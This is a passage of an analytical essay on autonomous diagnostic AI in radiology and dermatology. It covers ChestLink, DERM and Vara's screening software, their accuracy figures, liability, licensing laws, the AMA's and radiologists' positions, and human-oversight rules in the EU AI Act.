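ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European approval in March 2022. It writes the final report on chest X-rays that it classes as normal with high confidence, and leaves the rest to a radiologist. Oxipit called it the first approved imaging AI to make diagnoses autonomously, in *First autonomous AI medical imaging application*, although IDx-DR had been on sale for four years. The consultancy Hardian Health preferred the term "partial autonomy" in *Autonomous Radiology AI*. The certificate itself is ambiguous, as it covers a "standalone computer assisted diagnostic medical device", according to Oxipit's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?*.

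Oxipit (2022) publicised a Finnish study of 10,000 X-rays from primary care, in which ChestLink had a sensitivity of 99.8% and a specificity of 36.4% and missed no critical findings. It left almost every abnormal X-ray for a radiologist, but also nearly two-thirds of the normal ones. That balance is sensible for software that works alone, though it limits how much work the software can save.

Oxipit also reported 99% sensitivity and no clinically relevant errors across more than 500,000 X-rays in pilot projects, according to AuntMinnie's *Oxipit secures CE Mark for autonomous imaging AI*. Both claims can be true only if someone judged the missed abnormalities unimportant. If half of the X-rays were abnormal, 99% sensitivity would mean the software cleared about 2,500 abnormal ones. Most might show only an old fracture or a harmless scar, but a faint nodule behind the collarbone could look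 just as unimportant until it grew.

It is unclear how many hospitals let ChestLink report alone. Oxipit's chief executive expected fully autonomous use to begin in early 2023, according to DOTmed. The imaging company Sectra completed its purchase of Oxipit in April 2026, but AuntMinnie's *Sectra completes acquisition of AI firm Oxipit* doesn't give the number of sites. Unless the manufacturer has made a promise like Digital Diagnostics', a patient whose cancer ChestLink missed would have to show that the product was defective or that the hospital had used it carelessly. ChestLink provides daily summaries of the reports it issues alone, so a hospital that never looked at them would have trouble defending its oversight.

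### Skin lesions, and a maker that declines responsibility

DERM, from the London company Skin Analytics, analyses photographs of moles and other skin lesions. In February 2025 it received a CE certificate in Class III, the EU's highest risk class for medical devices, which is also valid in the UK. Vara and ChestLink are certified one class lower, although a missed breast cancer can be as deadly as a missed melanoma.

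In England, a general practitioner urgently refers a patient with suspected skin cancer, and clinic staff photograph the lesion through a magnifying lens. If DERM classifies the lesion as benign, the patient can receive a letter and leave the urgent pathway without a dermatologist seeing the picture. If DERM flags the lesion as possibly cancerous or precancerous, a dermatologist reviews the case. Under Skin Analytics' *Instructions for Use* (2026), DERM is for adults only and must not assess ulcerated lesions, lesions under a nail or on the palms or soles, or lesions a doctor has already biopsied.

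In May 2025, NICE approved DERM for three years of NHS use while the company gathers more evidence. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), NICE asks for a health professional to review the results of people with black or brown skin, because the studies included so few of them. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* advises hospitals to consider starting with a clinician's second read for every patient, and to move to autonomous use once they have "local confidence".

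Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* reports 25 NHS partners, and the company's *Frequently Asked Questions* reports over 260,000 NHS patients. A dermatologist checked the result for many of these patients, so neither figure shows how often DERM has discharged a patient without a dermatologist's review.

DERM seems to find about as many cancers as dermatologists do. In one study that NICE considered, DERM had a sensitivity of 94%, compared with 97% for dermatologists looking at photographs, with overlapping margins of error. In another, DERM had a sensitivity of 96.0%, compared with 93.8% for dermatologists who saw patients in person, but it correctly cleared only 45% of harmless lesions, while the dermatologists cleared 77%.

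The law firm Bevan Brittan (2025) repeated a more flattering figure, a "99.8% accuracy rate in ruling out cancer". According to Skin Analytics, this means that 99.8% of the patients DERM cleared of melanoma did not have it. If 2 in 100 patients have melanoma, a program that cleared everybody would score 98% on this measure. Sensitivity is a better guide to how many melanomas the software misses.

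Figures from NICE and Skin Analytics allow a rough estimate of what a human check costs. Suppose that a hospital receives 10,000 urgent referrals, DERM can assess 8,000 of them, and 6% of those patients (480) have cancer. NICE's outside assessors estimated that a professional's review might raise sensitivity from 95% to about 98%, which would reduce the number of missed cancers from 24 to about 10. Skin Analytics estimates that for 10,000 referrals the second read costs about £60,000 and uses the equivalent of 900 dermatologist appointments. Each extra cancer found would therefore cost roughly £4,000 and use about 60 appointments. That might seem worthwhile for a melanoma but less so for a slow-growing basal cell carcinoma, especially if patients with cancer are waiting for those appointments.

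The second readers were also very cautious. At two NHS trusts, they overturned 40% to 50% of the discharges DERM recommended. Most of those patients cannot have had cancer, or DERM's sensitivity would have been far lower.

On liability, Skin Analytics takes the opposite approach to Digital Diagnostics. In the notice at the front of its instructions, the company says it "cannot accept any financial or other responsibilities" arising from use of the product. The instructions make the hospital responsible for the letter to the patient, and a "Pathway Responsible Owner" responsible for decisions based on DERM's output.

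When DERM works alone, the owner decides beforehand which kinds of lesion the software may discharge and at what setting, but decides nothing about an individual patient's mole. If DERM misses a patient's melanoma, the owner could explain why the hospital trusted it with lesions like hers, but not why anyone thought hers was harmless.

The notice does not bind a patient who never agreed to it. It also fits poorly with the company's control over how DERM is used. Skin Analytics must approve each hospital's pathway, and it chose the standard settings, which aim for 95% sensitivity for melanoma. Dermatologists also miss melanomas, usually without agreeing on a rate beforehand, but a hospital that accepts these settings has agreed with the company in advance that DERM may miss one in 20.

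An NHS trust that had to compensate a patient could try to recover money from Skin Analytics. Dan Morris, a partner at Bevan Brittan, argues that courts could not fairly blame individual clinicians who had no part in the decision, and expects disputes to involve healthcare providers and AI developers instead. A trust could still be negligent in how it set up or supervised the service.

### How Vara supervises its software

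Vara's certificate, announced on 2 September 2026, covers organised breast screening, so the software may not clear women who have symptoms. It may report a mammogram as normal without a radiologist if it classifies the examination as clearly normal, and at least one radiologist must read each of the others. Vara (2026) attributes the approval to its monitoring system, called ATMON, as well as to the AI model. The system works in four steps:

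1. It sets an operating point for each site. This is the threshold that determines which mammograms the AI may call normal. A single national threshold might be too generous at a clinic with unusual equipment.
2. It checks daily performance signals, the health of the computer system and any change in the mammography machines.
3. It follows the site's cancer detection rate and recall rate.
4. If a signal moves outside its limits, it returns the whole site to full reading by radiologists.

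Vara's announcements do not give the limits or name anyone who will pay if a cleared mammogram turns out to show cancer. The patient would have the same choice of defendants as a ChestLink patient. The monitoring records would be important evidence, because she would have a strong case against the clinic if it had carried on after an alarm, and a better case against Vara if the limits had been too loose to raise one.

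No screening programme had to adopt the new mode, and Vara did not expect any to do so immediately. PRAIM, the large German study behind the certificate, tested radiologists reading with AI support, not the new mode. Hall (2026), in *The Reading Room Podcast*, mentions an announcement that Lunit's software would provide "autonomous second reading" in Stockholm. A second reader works alongside a first reader, so a radiologist can still look at every mammogram.

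### What 100,000 mammograms would involve

Imagine a programme that screens 100,000 women, 670 of whom have breast cancer. Two radiologists read every mammogram until the programme lets AI report 60,000 of them as normal. Suppose that 3 in 10,000 of these hide a cancer:

60,000 × 3 ÷ 10,000 = 18 cancers that no human sees

The number of readings saved depends on what happens to the other 40,000 mammograms. These figures leave out meetings about difficult cases.

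| Arrangement | Human readings | Readings saved |
|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists read everything | 200,000 | None |
| AI clears 60,000 and two radiologists read the rest | 80,000 | 120,000 (60%) |
| AI clears 60,000 and one radiologist reads the rest | 40,000 | 160,000 (80%) |

Two radiologists would miss many more than 18 of the 670 cancers. At the Swedish trial's 73.8% sensitivity for double reading, they would miss about 176. Some of those would have been too small to see, or would not yet have existed, at the time of the mammogram.

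Radiologists would keep missing cancers among the 40,000 mammograms they still read, and the 18 would partly add to that total, so it would be misleading to conclude that the AI is ten times safer. The important question is how many of the 18 radiologists would have found.

In the German study, radiologists read 260,739 examinations with AI support, according to The Next Web. The software tagged somewhat more than half as normal, or about 150,000, and radiologists found 20 cancers among these. At the same rate, they would find roughly 8 in the 60,000 examinations of this example, which the programme would miss if only the AI read them. The true number could be larger, because the "normal" tag may have made the German radiologists less careful, but it could not exceed 18.

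The programme could make up for this if AI support helped radiologists find more cancers in the other 40,000 mammograms. At the 80.5% sensitivity the Swedish trial reported with AI, a programme of this size would find about 45 more cancers. But at least one radiologist read every mammogram in that trial, so nobody knows how much of the gain would remain if radiologists read only some of the mammograms.

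The savings also look smaller in hours than in readings. At the German study's median reading times of 16 to 30 seconds, 120,000 readings take 530 to 1,000 hours, or four to eight months for a radiologist who works 1,600 hours a year. The real saving may be larger because medians leave out the effect of a few slow readings, but removing 60% of the readings would still remove less than 60% of the work.

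A site monitoring its AI would have difficulty noticing a rise in missed cancers. Suppose the site screens 10,000 women a year, or about 200 a week. If the AI normally clears 120 mammograms a week and suddenly clears 150, the site can tell within a week that something has changed. But the 6,000 mammograms the AI normally clears in a year would include only about two cancers. If that number doubled to four, the site would detect two fewer cancers out of roughly 50, a drop well within ordinary chance variation.

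Checking a sample would not help much either. If radiologists reread 10% of the cleared mammograms, as American laboratories do with negative smears, they would find a missed cancer about once every five years. A programme would instead have to combine results from many sites and trace the women who later developed cancer. That takes a year or more, so the daily signals are useful mainly for catching sudden faults.

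### Rules that require a physician

American mammography law would prevent a clinic from using Vara to report results with no doctor reading the mammograms, even if the FDA cleared it. The Mammography Quality Standards Act of 1992 requires a qualified physician to interpret mammograms, and its regulations require the report to name that physician. Medicare's legal definition of a screening mammogram also includes a physician's interpretation. Congress would probably have to change both laws before a clinic could send out a result from software alone and bill Medicare for it.

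State law is also an obstacle, because states generally reserve diagnosis for licensed professionals and software cannot hold a licence. FDA authorisation does not settle whether software may diagnose under state law, since the FDA regulates devices and the states regulate medical practice. IDx-DR fits into the existing system more easily because it is a prescription device, so the patient stays in the care of the clinic that orders the test.

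*A reimbursement framework for artificial intelligence in healthcare* describes how IDx-DR gained acceptance after its authorisation in 2018. The American Diabetes Association supported autonomous AI for eye examinations in its 2020 standards of care. The organisation behind a widely used measure of healthcare quality then let the AI test count as a patient's eye examination. National payment followed in 2021. It probably helped that many of the patients were not seeing an eye specialist, so the software took less income from specialists than a machine that cleared mammograms would take from radiologists.

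Vara would probably need a change in German rules before it could use its new certificate in its home country. A CE certificate allows the company to sell the product, but each country decides how its screening programme works. Germany's radiation law allows X-ray screening of healthy people only where a federal regulation permits that kind of screening, and its breast screening programme requires two doctors to read each mammogram independently.

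In England, the argument was over whether such a rule existed. In December 2022 the British Association of Dermatologists wrote that the law required a consultant or a member of the consultant's team to see every patient referred urgently for suspected skin cancer, and that AI had no legal remit to triage these patients independently. Skin Analytics replied in its *Response to the British Association of Dermatologists Letter* (2022) that it had taken legal advice and knew of no such law. It suspected that the association was thinking of patients' rights under the NHS Constitution. NICE and NHS England have since allowed autonomous use, which suggests that the association had described its members' customary jurisdiction rather than a legal barrier. In Abbott's terms, the dermatologists had jurisdiction in the workplace and assumed that they also had it in law.

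### Is it safe to remove the reader?

The case for autonomy is strongest when the alternative is no test at all. Suppose 200 of 1,000 people with diabetes have retinopathy that needs a specialist's attention. If half of those 200 see an eye specialist, and the specialist detects 73% of cases, 73 people get a diagnosis. (Abràmoff and colleagues cite three detection rates for ophthalmologists, of which 73% is the highest and the others are about a third.) If a primary care clinic instead tests 90% of the 200 with software that detects 87% of cases, about 157 people get a diagnosis. Specialists would have found about 131 if they had seen the same 90%, so most of the improvement comes from reaching more people, not from the software's accuracy.

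This argument is weaker for breast screening in Europe, where the women have already come for a mammogram and radiologists are available to read it, though there may be too few. But removing normal mammograms might help radiologists find the remaining cancers, because people miss fewer targets when targets are more common. In the example, 652 cancers remain among the 40,000 mammograms radiologists read, or about 1 in 61, compared with 1 in 149 before.

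Letting AI report results on its own also avoids relying on a doctor's check that is mainly a formality. If no doctor reads a mammogram, the hospital and the AI's maker cannot pretend that a doctor checked it.

Amy Patel, a breast radiologist in Missouri who helps lead the American College of Radiology's lobbying, told Hall that she doubted whether the evidence and regulation were strong enough to remove a human reader. She also worried that an algorithm might go wrong despite monitoring. Her worry is reasonable because one fault can affect every site at once. Vara processes more than 250,000 screening examinations a month. If it cleared 60% of them without a human reader, and a bad update tripled the missed cancers from 3 to 9 per 10,000, about 90 more women a month would wrongly receive a normal result.

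In the same discussion, Wendie Berg, a breast radiologist at the University of Pittsburgh, raised a concern about pay. Many breast radiologists are paid by the volume of work they do, and screening provides much of that volume. If AI took the easy mammograms, they would be left with the complex cases and their pay could change dramatically. Larson's theory of market closure would predict this concern. It helps explain why a profession short of staff might not welcome AI's help, though it does not make Patel's doubts about the evidence less valid.

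Some patients are also uneasy. The lay members of NICE's committee preferred to have suspicious lesions examined in person, and feared that people cleared by AI would distrust the result and go back to their general practitioner. If enough of them did, the software would shift work from dermatologists to general practitioners without reducing the total by much. NHS England recommends that patients give informed consent before DERM analyses their pictures.

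The most common objection to AI reporting without a doctor concerns accountability. Seth argues in *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk* that without a radiologist "the clear chain of accountability disappears" and the hospital, the doctor and the vendor may each blame the others. Seth is a radiologist and an executive at Rad AI, which sells software to radiologists, so he has an interest in keeping them. He was answering Mitchell Katz, a hospital manager acting as radiologists' rival, who runs New York City's public hospitals and had said that AI could already replace "a great deal of radiologists".

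Digital Diagnostics shows that a maker can agree in advance to pay, which answers part of Seth's objection. But a harmed patient wants an explanation as well as money. A woman whose cancer the AI missed would have no radiologist to ask what her mammogram looked like that day, but she could still ask who chose the threshold, how many missed cancers they had expected and whether the monitoring had shown anything wrong. A named doctor could answer those questions if the programme had made one responsible for the whole service.

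In a UK survey described by Bevan Brittan, 34% of respondents would hold the individual clinician responsible if AI missed a problem, 24% would blame the hospital and 6% the technology company. But if the AI had reported the result autonomously, that clinician would not have seen the image.

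## How are medical bodies, employers and regulators redrawing the doctor's role?

The British Association of Dermatologists thought the law reserved suspected skin cancers for its members, but this was probably only a custom. American doctors' organisations want to turn a similar custom into law. In Abbott's terms, they already hold this claim in the workplace and are now taking it to the public and to legislatures. Some hospital executives want the rules to reserve less work for doctors. Regulators in Europe and the United States are deciding how much human oversight to demand.

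### Asking the FDA to wait

In February 2020 the FDA held a workshop on AI in radiology. Participants discussed, among other topics, software that would identify normal scans, or rule out a critical disease, without a radiologist. The American College of Radiology and the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) then wrote to the agency. They asked it not to develop a regulatory pathway for such software yet, according to Ridley's *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*.

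The two organisations wrote in their letter that hospitals use different scanners and settings, and that published studies suggested algorithms often perform poorly across varied groups of patients. They added that there was no established way to ensure an algorithm kept working after a hospital installed it. They also wrote that a radiologist considers the patient's circumstances and notices things nobody asked about, such as a faint nodule on an X-ray taken for a collapsed lung. They wanted the FDA to wait until supervised AI was in wider use and had a documented safety record.

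They did support autonomy for software that would look for undiagnosed chronic diseases, such as emphysema or osteoporosis, in patients scanned for another reason, and send the finding straight to the team caring for them. Radiologists often notice these diseases, but the finding tends to be overlooked in the report.

Some of the conditions in the letter are now closer to being met. Seth wrote in AuntMinnie that roughly half of US radiologists use AI in some capacity, and Vara's monitoring system is an attempt to track performance over time. But the letter did not say how much use, or what level of accuracy, would be enough, so radiologists can cite it whether or not they think the time has come.

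### "At the direction of the treating physician"

The AMA took a broader position at its annual meeting in June 2026. Henry, in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*, reports that delegates told the AMA to lobby for laws on autonomous and semi-autonomous AI in diagnosis, prescribing and care management. Such AI would have to fit into a physician-led team and work "at the direction of the treating physician". It would also need auditable data showing that it is safe and effective. In its press release, the AMA called AI an assistive tool, "not an autonomous decision-maker". The policy directs the AMA's lobbying but does not bind any doctor or hospital.

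*美國醫學會推醫療AI新政 確保醫師主導而非取代專業* (康, 2026), a Chinese-language news report on the meeting, describes some of the arguments behind the policy. In one case, an AI reading a laboratory report mistook a patient's haemoglobin level for HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar. A healthy haemoglobin level of 13 would indicate badly uncontrolled diabetes if it were an HbA1c result. Some doctors also feared that poor communities would get care from algorithms while other patients still saw a physician.

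The wording protects radiologists less than it seems to. The treating physician of a patient with chest pain is the emergency doctor, not the radiologist who reads the X-ray. An emergency doctor who asked an AI to read the X-ray and acted on the result would arguably satisfy the policy, with no radiologist involved. IDx-DR, the autonomous eye test, could also satisfy it, because a clinic's doctor orders the test. Vara's software would be less likely to satisfy it, since a healthy woman at a screening unit has no treating physician there.

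### Can software hold a licence?

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax rules for companies that want to try something new. In January 2026 it let a company called Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions without a doctor. The pilot covers about 190 common drugs for people who already take them, and excludes painkillers, drugs for attention deficit disorder and injections. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the software works alone. This is a modest test, because even if the doctors found no errors in 250 renewals, the true error rate could be as high as about 1 in 80.

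Doctors quoted in the Chinese-language report objected that renewing a drug for diabetes or depression is more than paperwork, since the patient may need a different dose or drug. The case for the pilot is that people who run out of blood pressure tablets and cannot get an appointment may stop taking them.

Two proposals would go further than Utah. The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would let AI prescribe drugs if the FDA had authorised it and the state allowed it. The Cicero Institute, a policy group in Austin, Texas, has written a model state bill that would create an "autonomous artificial intelligence provider". *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (Tyroch, 2026), a resolution for the AMA's section for doctors in private practice, cited both proposals and the Utah pilot. It called for model laws to stop AI from replacing physicians in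 prescribing or managing care, and to prevent the Federation of State Medical Boards from enabling independent licences for AI.

This matters to radiologists, even though none of it is about scans, because state licensing laws are one of the obstacles to software that reports mammograms without a radiologist. A state that licensed an AI to practise medicine would remove that obstacle for reading images as well as for prescribing drugs.

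In June the delegates adopted a study of how states might regulate and license AI that performs clinical functions, a milder step than Tyroch had proposed. By November the AMA had settled on a policy, and it headed its account "Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI". A month earlier, Becker's Hospital Review's *AMA* (2026) had reported a different emphasis, that AI agents must "earn clinical authority through evidence". The two positions are compatible if an AI can earn authority to do particular tasks but never a licence to practise in general. The AMA would then have to specify which tasks an AI could do and how much evidence it would need.

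Some prominent doctors disagree with the AMA altogether. In August 2026, Ezekiel Emanuel, a former White House health adviser, and colleagues argued in the journal JAMA that generative AI rivals or beats doctors at several mental tasks, including diagnosis. They expected AI to be ready to work alone in at least some areas by 2030, and thought keeping a human in the loop might worsen results. The chest X-ray experiment described earlier gives some support to that last claim, since radiologists gained nothing on average from an AI more accurate than most of them.

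John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, told Owens (2026), in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, that he did not think carrying out a diagnostic test amounted to practising medicine, which he called an art. The AMA had just published a list of the doctor's lasting responsibilities, which include human connection, clinical judgement and stewardship of technology. This is a good defence of a family doctor but a poor one of a radiologist who reads scans from home all day, because it comes close to conceding that reading scans is only a test.

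### The argument over replacing radiologists in New York

Mitchell Katz, who trained in internal medicine, runs NYC Health + Hospitals, the largest public hospital system in the United States. At a Crain's New York Business panel on 25 March 2026, he said that hospitals could already use AI to replace "a great deal of radiologists" if they took on "the regulatory challenge", according to Radiology Business' *CEO of America's largest public hospital system says he's ready to replace*.

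Katz's plan was for AI to read mammograms first and for radiologists to check only the abnormal ones. Katz thought more women could be screened and expected "major savings", because radiologists have become more expensive as demand for scans has grown. Katz asked the other chief executives on the panel why they should not all press New York State to allow it. Sandra Scott, who runs One Brooklyn Health, a small hospital group with little money to spare, said it would be "a game-changer".

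David Lubarsky, head of the Westchester Medical Center Health Network, said that the AI his hospitals use is better than human readers, and that when it gives a negative result to a woman who is not at high risk, it is wrong only about 3 times in 10,000. That is lower than the rate in a national benchmark published in 2017, in which American radiologists missed about 8 cancers per 10,000 mammograms, but the two figures may not be comparable. The benchmark counts every cancer that appeared within a year. If the Westchester figure counts only cancers that a radiologist found on the same mammogram, it leaves out those that the radiologist and the AI both missed. Excluding high-risk women would also lower the Westchester figure.

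Katz's argument is better on access than on cost. Suppose a hospital system screens 100,000 women a year and the AI clears 90,000 of them. At three minutes per mammogram, radiologists would save 4,500 hours, the work of nearly three people. At the average salary of $571,000 for 1,600 hours' work, that is about $1.6 million, not counting benefits or the cost of the AI. The saving would be noticeable, but three extra radiologists in a city that is short of them might be worth more to patients.

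Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, soon responded, telling Radiology Business that AI-only reading "would immediately result in patient harm and death" and calling hospital administrators "confidently uninformed". The software would certainly miss some cancers, and some women would be harmed as a result. Radiologists miss cancers too, and Suhail did not compare the software with them.

On 6 April the Doctors Council, a union whose members include doctors in Katz's own hospitals, said it was "deeply disappointed". In *Doctors Council Response to Comments Made by Mitch Katz* (Quee, 2026), the union's president, Frances Quee, asked management to "value healers over algorithms" and said the union would seek clarification from Katz. The union welcomed technology that strengthens doctors' judgement without replacing it. Like Scott, Quee appealed to the needs of safety-net hospitals, which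 treat many patients with little or no insurance. Scott saw AI as a way to serve those patients, while the AMA delegates feared it would leave them with second-class care.

Jack Brunner, director of radiology for Los Angeles County's health department, where he once reported to Katz's deputy, answered the argument about money at a radiology meeting on 12 April. As AuntMinnie's *ARRS* reported, the department has an annual budget of $9.2 billion and expects a deficit of $1.2 billion within four years. Radiologists account for less than 1% of the budget, so replacing them all would save less than $92 million, or under 8% of the deficit. Brunner concluded that AI would not rescue the department's finances. He is right, but most hospital managers would still welcome savings of that size, and his argument does not cover access.

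Brunner also thought that the technology was not ready and that lawyers, legislators and lobbyists would resist changing the rules. Katz had probably underestimated how hard it would be to change them. New York could change its own regulations, but federal law would still require a physician to interpret every mammogram. Chest X-rays have no equivalent law, so they might be an easier place to start, though a hospital would still need to work out Medicare payment.

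Brunner urged radiologists to insist on joining the meetings where hospitals make such decisions. He proposed that they weigh the costs and benefits of each AI product before purchase and monitor its performance afterwards. If hospitals agreed, radiologists would gain some control over the software that Katz wanted to replace them with, much as Freidson's theory predicts.

### How radiologists describe their own work

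Interviews suggest that many radiologists had begun to describe their job differently before Katz spoke. *How artificial intelligence is reshaping the autonomy and boundary work of radiologists* (2024), by the Italian sociologists Linda Lombi and Eleonora Rossero, draws on in-depth interviews with 12 radiologists. They generally did not think AI reduced their freedom to make decisions. They were more worried about their authority as the experts on what an image shows.

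They defended that authority in two ways. Some accepted that AI could interpret images accurately, but stressed that radiologists' knowledge goes beyond interpretation. Others wanted radiologists to become the experts in using AI, which would set them apart from other doctors. The first approach resembles Abbott's prediction that specialists will move towards inference when a machine can diagnose. The second treats AI as new territory, as radiologists once treated CT and MRI.

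*Implementation of artificial intelligence (AI) applications in radiology* (Strohm and colleagues, 2020) is a Dutch study based on 24 interviews in seven hospitals. Among the things that most helped hospitals adopt AI was a "local champion", an enthusiast who pushed a project forward. Inconsistent performance and the lack of an organised process for introducing the software held them back. Trust in AI varied widely among radiologists and the doctors who refer patients to them. Overseeing AI may become part of a radiologist's job, but in these hospitals it began as a task for whoever was interested.

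In a 2021 international survey of 1,041 radiologists and trainees, 38% feared that AI would replace them. Those with only a basic knowledge of AI were more likely to be afraid. This could mean that learning about AI is reassuring, or that people who like AI learn more about it.

These studies report what radiologists say about their work, which may differ from what they do. In two of the three departments that Lebovitz and colleagues observed, radiologists seldom weighed the AI's opinion, though they were supposed to. Twelve interviews are too few to show how common a view is, and all three studies predate the newest drafting tools.

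### New duties, and which of them bind

Whatever radiologists call their role, it now comes with extra work. Most of the rules behind this work are voluntary.

**Choosing tools.** AMA policy, which Tyroch's resolution reprints, asks makers to disclose a product's limitations, the data they trained it on and how they tested it. It tells hospitals not to use AI whose risks they cannot manage. Neither instruction is binding. In England, a safety standard called DCB0160 requires NHS organisations to assess the hazards of a health IT system before they use it and to appoint a registered clinician as clinical safety officer. An NHS hospital that lets software report alone therefore already has a named person who must be able to explain why it seemed safe.

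Federal rules require American pathology laboratories to test AI software locally, but no similar rule covers radiology departments. The American College of Radiology runs a programme called ARCH-AI, which recognises departments that follow the College's recommendations for selecting AI and checking its performance. Because the programme is voluntary, the departments that most need to test their software may be the least likely to join.

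In 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published voluntary guidance with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group. They ask hospitals to monitor AI for declining performance after installation and to report safety problems confidentially. The Joint Commission could later make following the guidance a condition of accreditation, which hospitals could hardly ignore. The EU's AI Act will make monitoring a legal duty.

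The AMA wants the medical record to show when AI has directly affected a patient's care, but it does not ask doctors to note whether they agreed with the AI. NHS Resolution advises doctors to give their reasons but does not require it. Without a record of disagreements, a hospital cannot work out how often its radiologists were right to overrule the software.

Some American states have binding laws on telling patients about AI. Since September 2025, Texas has required practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients and to review the records it creates. California requires a notice on messages about a patient's health written by generative AI, unless a licensed professional has reviewed them.

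The AMA has adopted a policy to develop model AI learning objectives for medical schools and AI courses for practising doctors, but schools don't have to use the objectives. A doctor who knows how AI works may still be unable to work without it, and none of the rules above sets aside time for trainees to practise on scans that AI hasn't marked.

| Duty | Binding rule | Voluntary standard |
|---|---|---|
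| Choosing tools | DCB0160, in the NHS in England | AMA policy |
| Testing locally | Federal laboratory rules, for US pathology | ARCH-AI, for US radiology |
| Watching for decline | EU AI Act, from August 2028 | Joint Commission guidance |
| Recording disagreements | None of those above | NHS Resolution's advice |
| Telling patients | State laws, such as those of Texas and California | AMA policy |
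| Training juniors | None of those above | AMA policy |

### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act gives the most detailed legal account of oversight. It applies to "high-risk" systems. Most diagnostic software counts as high-risk because an outside body must assess it before its maker can sell it in the EU. Lawmakers have delayed these rules for medical devices by a year, to August 2028. A product already on sale by then will be exempt until its maker significantly changes the design.

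Article 14 is mainly a duty on the maker, who must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it goes wrong;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or override its result;
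- stop it safely.

For software that drafts X-ray reports, this might mean telling radiologists which findings the drafts most often omit, and making it as easy to discard a draft as to approve it. Awareness may not help much, however, since training and explanations often failed to stop readers from following bad advice in the experiments described earlier.

Article 26 of the Act requires the hospital to follow the maker's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A hospital that gave oversight to a junior radiologist with no power to switch the software off would be breaking the law. The hospital must also monitor the system and, if the system seems to present a risk, stop using it and tell the maker.

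Article 14 probably doesn't require a doctor to look at every case. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, the same article generally requires two people to confirm each match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers evidently knew how to require a check on every result, and they did not require one for medical devices. Vara could argue that its monitoring system amounts to effective oversight. A critic could answer that nobody can override a result without seeing it.

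The Act also does not require the overseer to be a doctor. A medical physicist or an engineer might be better at spotting that a new X-ray machine has made the software less reliable. The Act therefore leaves the supervision of AI open to several occupations, whereas the AMA would reserve it for physicians.

Article 14 may never apply to medical devices in this form. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving these devices to a different part of the AI Act, where the requirements would apply to manufacturers only through the separate law on medical devices.

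### Should regulators examine AI like a doctor?

In August 2026 the FDA issued a discussion paper that considered assessing generative AI devices in much the way that doctors are assessed, as Owens reported. The agency normally authorises a device for a stated use, such as detecting a pneumothorax on a chest X-ray, after a study of that use. This works badly for a general model that can answer almost any question about almost any scan, because no company could run a study for every possible use.

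New radiologists pass examinations on a sample of cases rather than every disease, work for years under supervision and then practise with growing independence. A regulator could treat AI similarly by requiring it to pass a broad examination, then having a doctor review every result for a period and only some results after that. Utah's rule about the first 250 renewals is a small version of this.

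The comparison has limits. Examiners assume that a candidate who can describe a pneumothorax on a film has looked at it, but some models can answer questions about chest X-rays without using the image. A mediocre model makes the same mistakes in every hospital that uses it. An update may also turn a model that passed into one the examiners never tested, so any such scheme would have to retest AI after each important change.

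Monitoring after sale may therefore matter more than the examination. In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comments on how to measure AI devices' performance in everyday use, including how to detect a decline. The two radiology organisations had complained five years earlier that there was no such method. The AMA has called for risk-based oversight of generative AI devices. Its position is awkward, because the AMA would find it harder to insist that software can never be licensed as doctors are if a regulator began examining software in the same way as doctors.

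The discussion paper does not change any rules, and Owens points out that it leaves open who would be liable for the AI's errors and how anyone would pay for the care it provides.

### Protecting patients, or protecting work?

Doctors' organisations say they want to keep physicians in charge for patients' sake, but critics suspect these organisations want to protect doctors' incomes and status. Both motives usually lead to the same policy, so the useful evidence comes from cases where they might lead to different ones.

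The radiologists' letter of 2020 opposed software that would take over the reading of scans but supported software that would look for extra diseases. A trade association protecting its members' work would draw the line there, but so would a cautious doctor. If software that looks for osteoporosis misses a case, the patient is no worse off than before because a radiologist still reads the scan, whereas nobody else will look for a cancer missed by software that clears mammograms.

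Radiologists widely used the older mammography software once Medicare paid more for it, even after a large study had found no clear benefit. That software left their own reading in place, and their organisations asked for much stronger evidence for software that would remove a reading. The greater risk justifies some of this difference, but the payments surely played a part.

The AMA's definition of a suitable overseer also suggests an interest in closing the market. Its policy says that, with few exceptions, there should be a "qualified human" in the loop, meaning a licensed physician who could provide the same service without AI. Requiring the ability to work without AI is sensible, since a reader who depends on the software is badly placed to catch what it misses, but requiring a physician is harder to justify on safety grounds alone. The Royal College of Radiologists accepts some reports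 by radiographers. Under the AMA's definition, a radiographer excellent at reading chest films could not be the qualified human who checks an AI's reading of them.

The AMA opposes other rivals besides AI. It has long campaigned against independent practice by nurse practitioners. At its June 2026 meeting it also adopted a policy against corporate control of medicine, according to Fierce Healthcare's *From Medicaid work requirement exemptions to AI safeguards in coverage*, and affirmed its support for physicians' ownership of practices. A general wish for doctors to keep control explains all of this better than concern about the accuracy of software does, though the AMA would say that doctors' control protects patients from both algorithms and investors.

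Doctors have also done a lot to hand work to AI. Kristina Lång, who led the Swedish screening trial, is a breast radiologist, and Michael Abràmoff, who invented IDx-DR, is an ophthalmologist. Market closure does not explain their behaviour well, though Abràmoff also founded the company that sells the test. Medical bodies may be more protective than many of their members because they answer to every member, including those with the most to lose.

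Doctors' safety concerns can be valid even if doctors are self-interested. Others have interests too, since Katz has a budget to balance and Vara and Doctronic have products to sell. A better test of the doctors' organisations is whether any evidence could change their minds. In the 2020 letter, they asked for evidence but set no threshold. The AMA's refusal to license AI does not depend on evidence, so it is easier to explain as a concern about accountability than about accuracy. A medical board can question a doctor, suspend them and end their career, but it is not obvious what the same penalties would mean for software.
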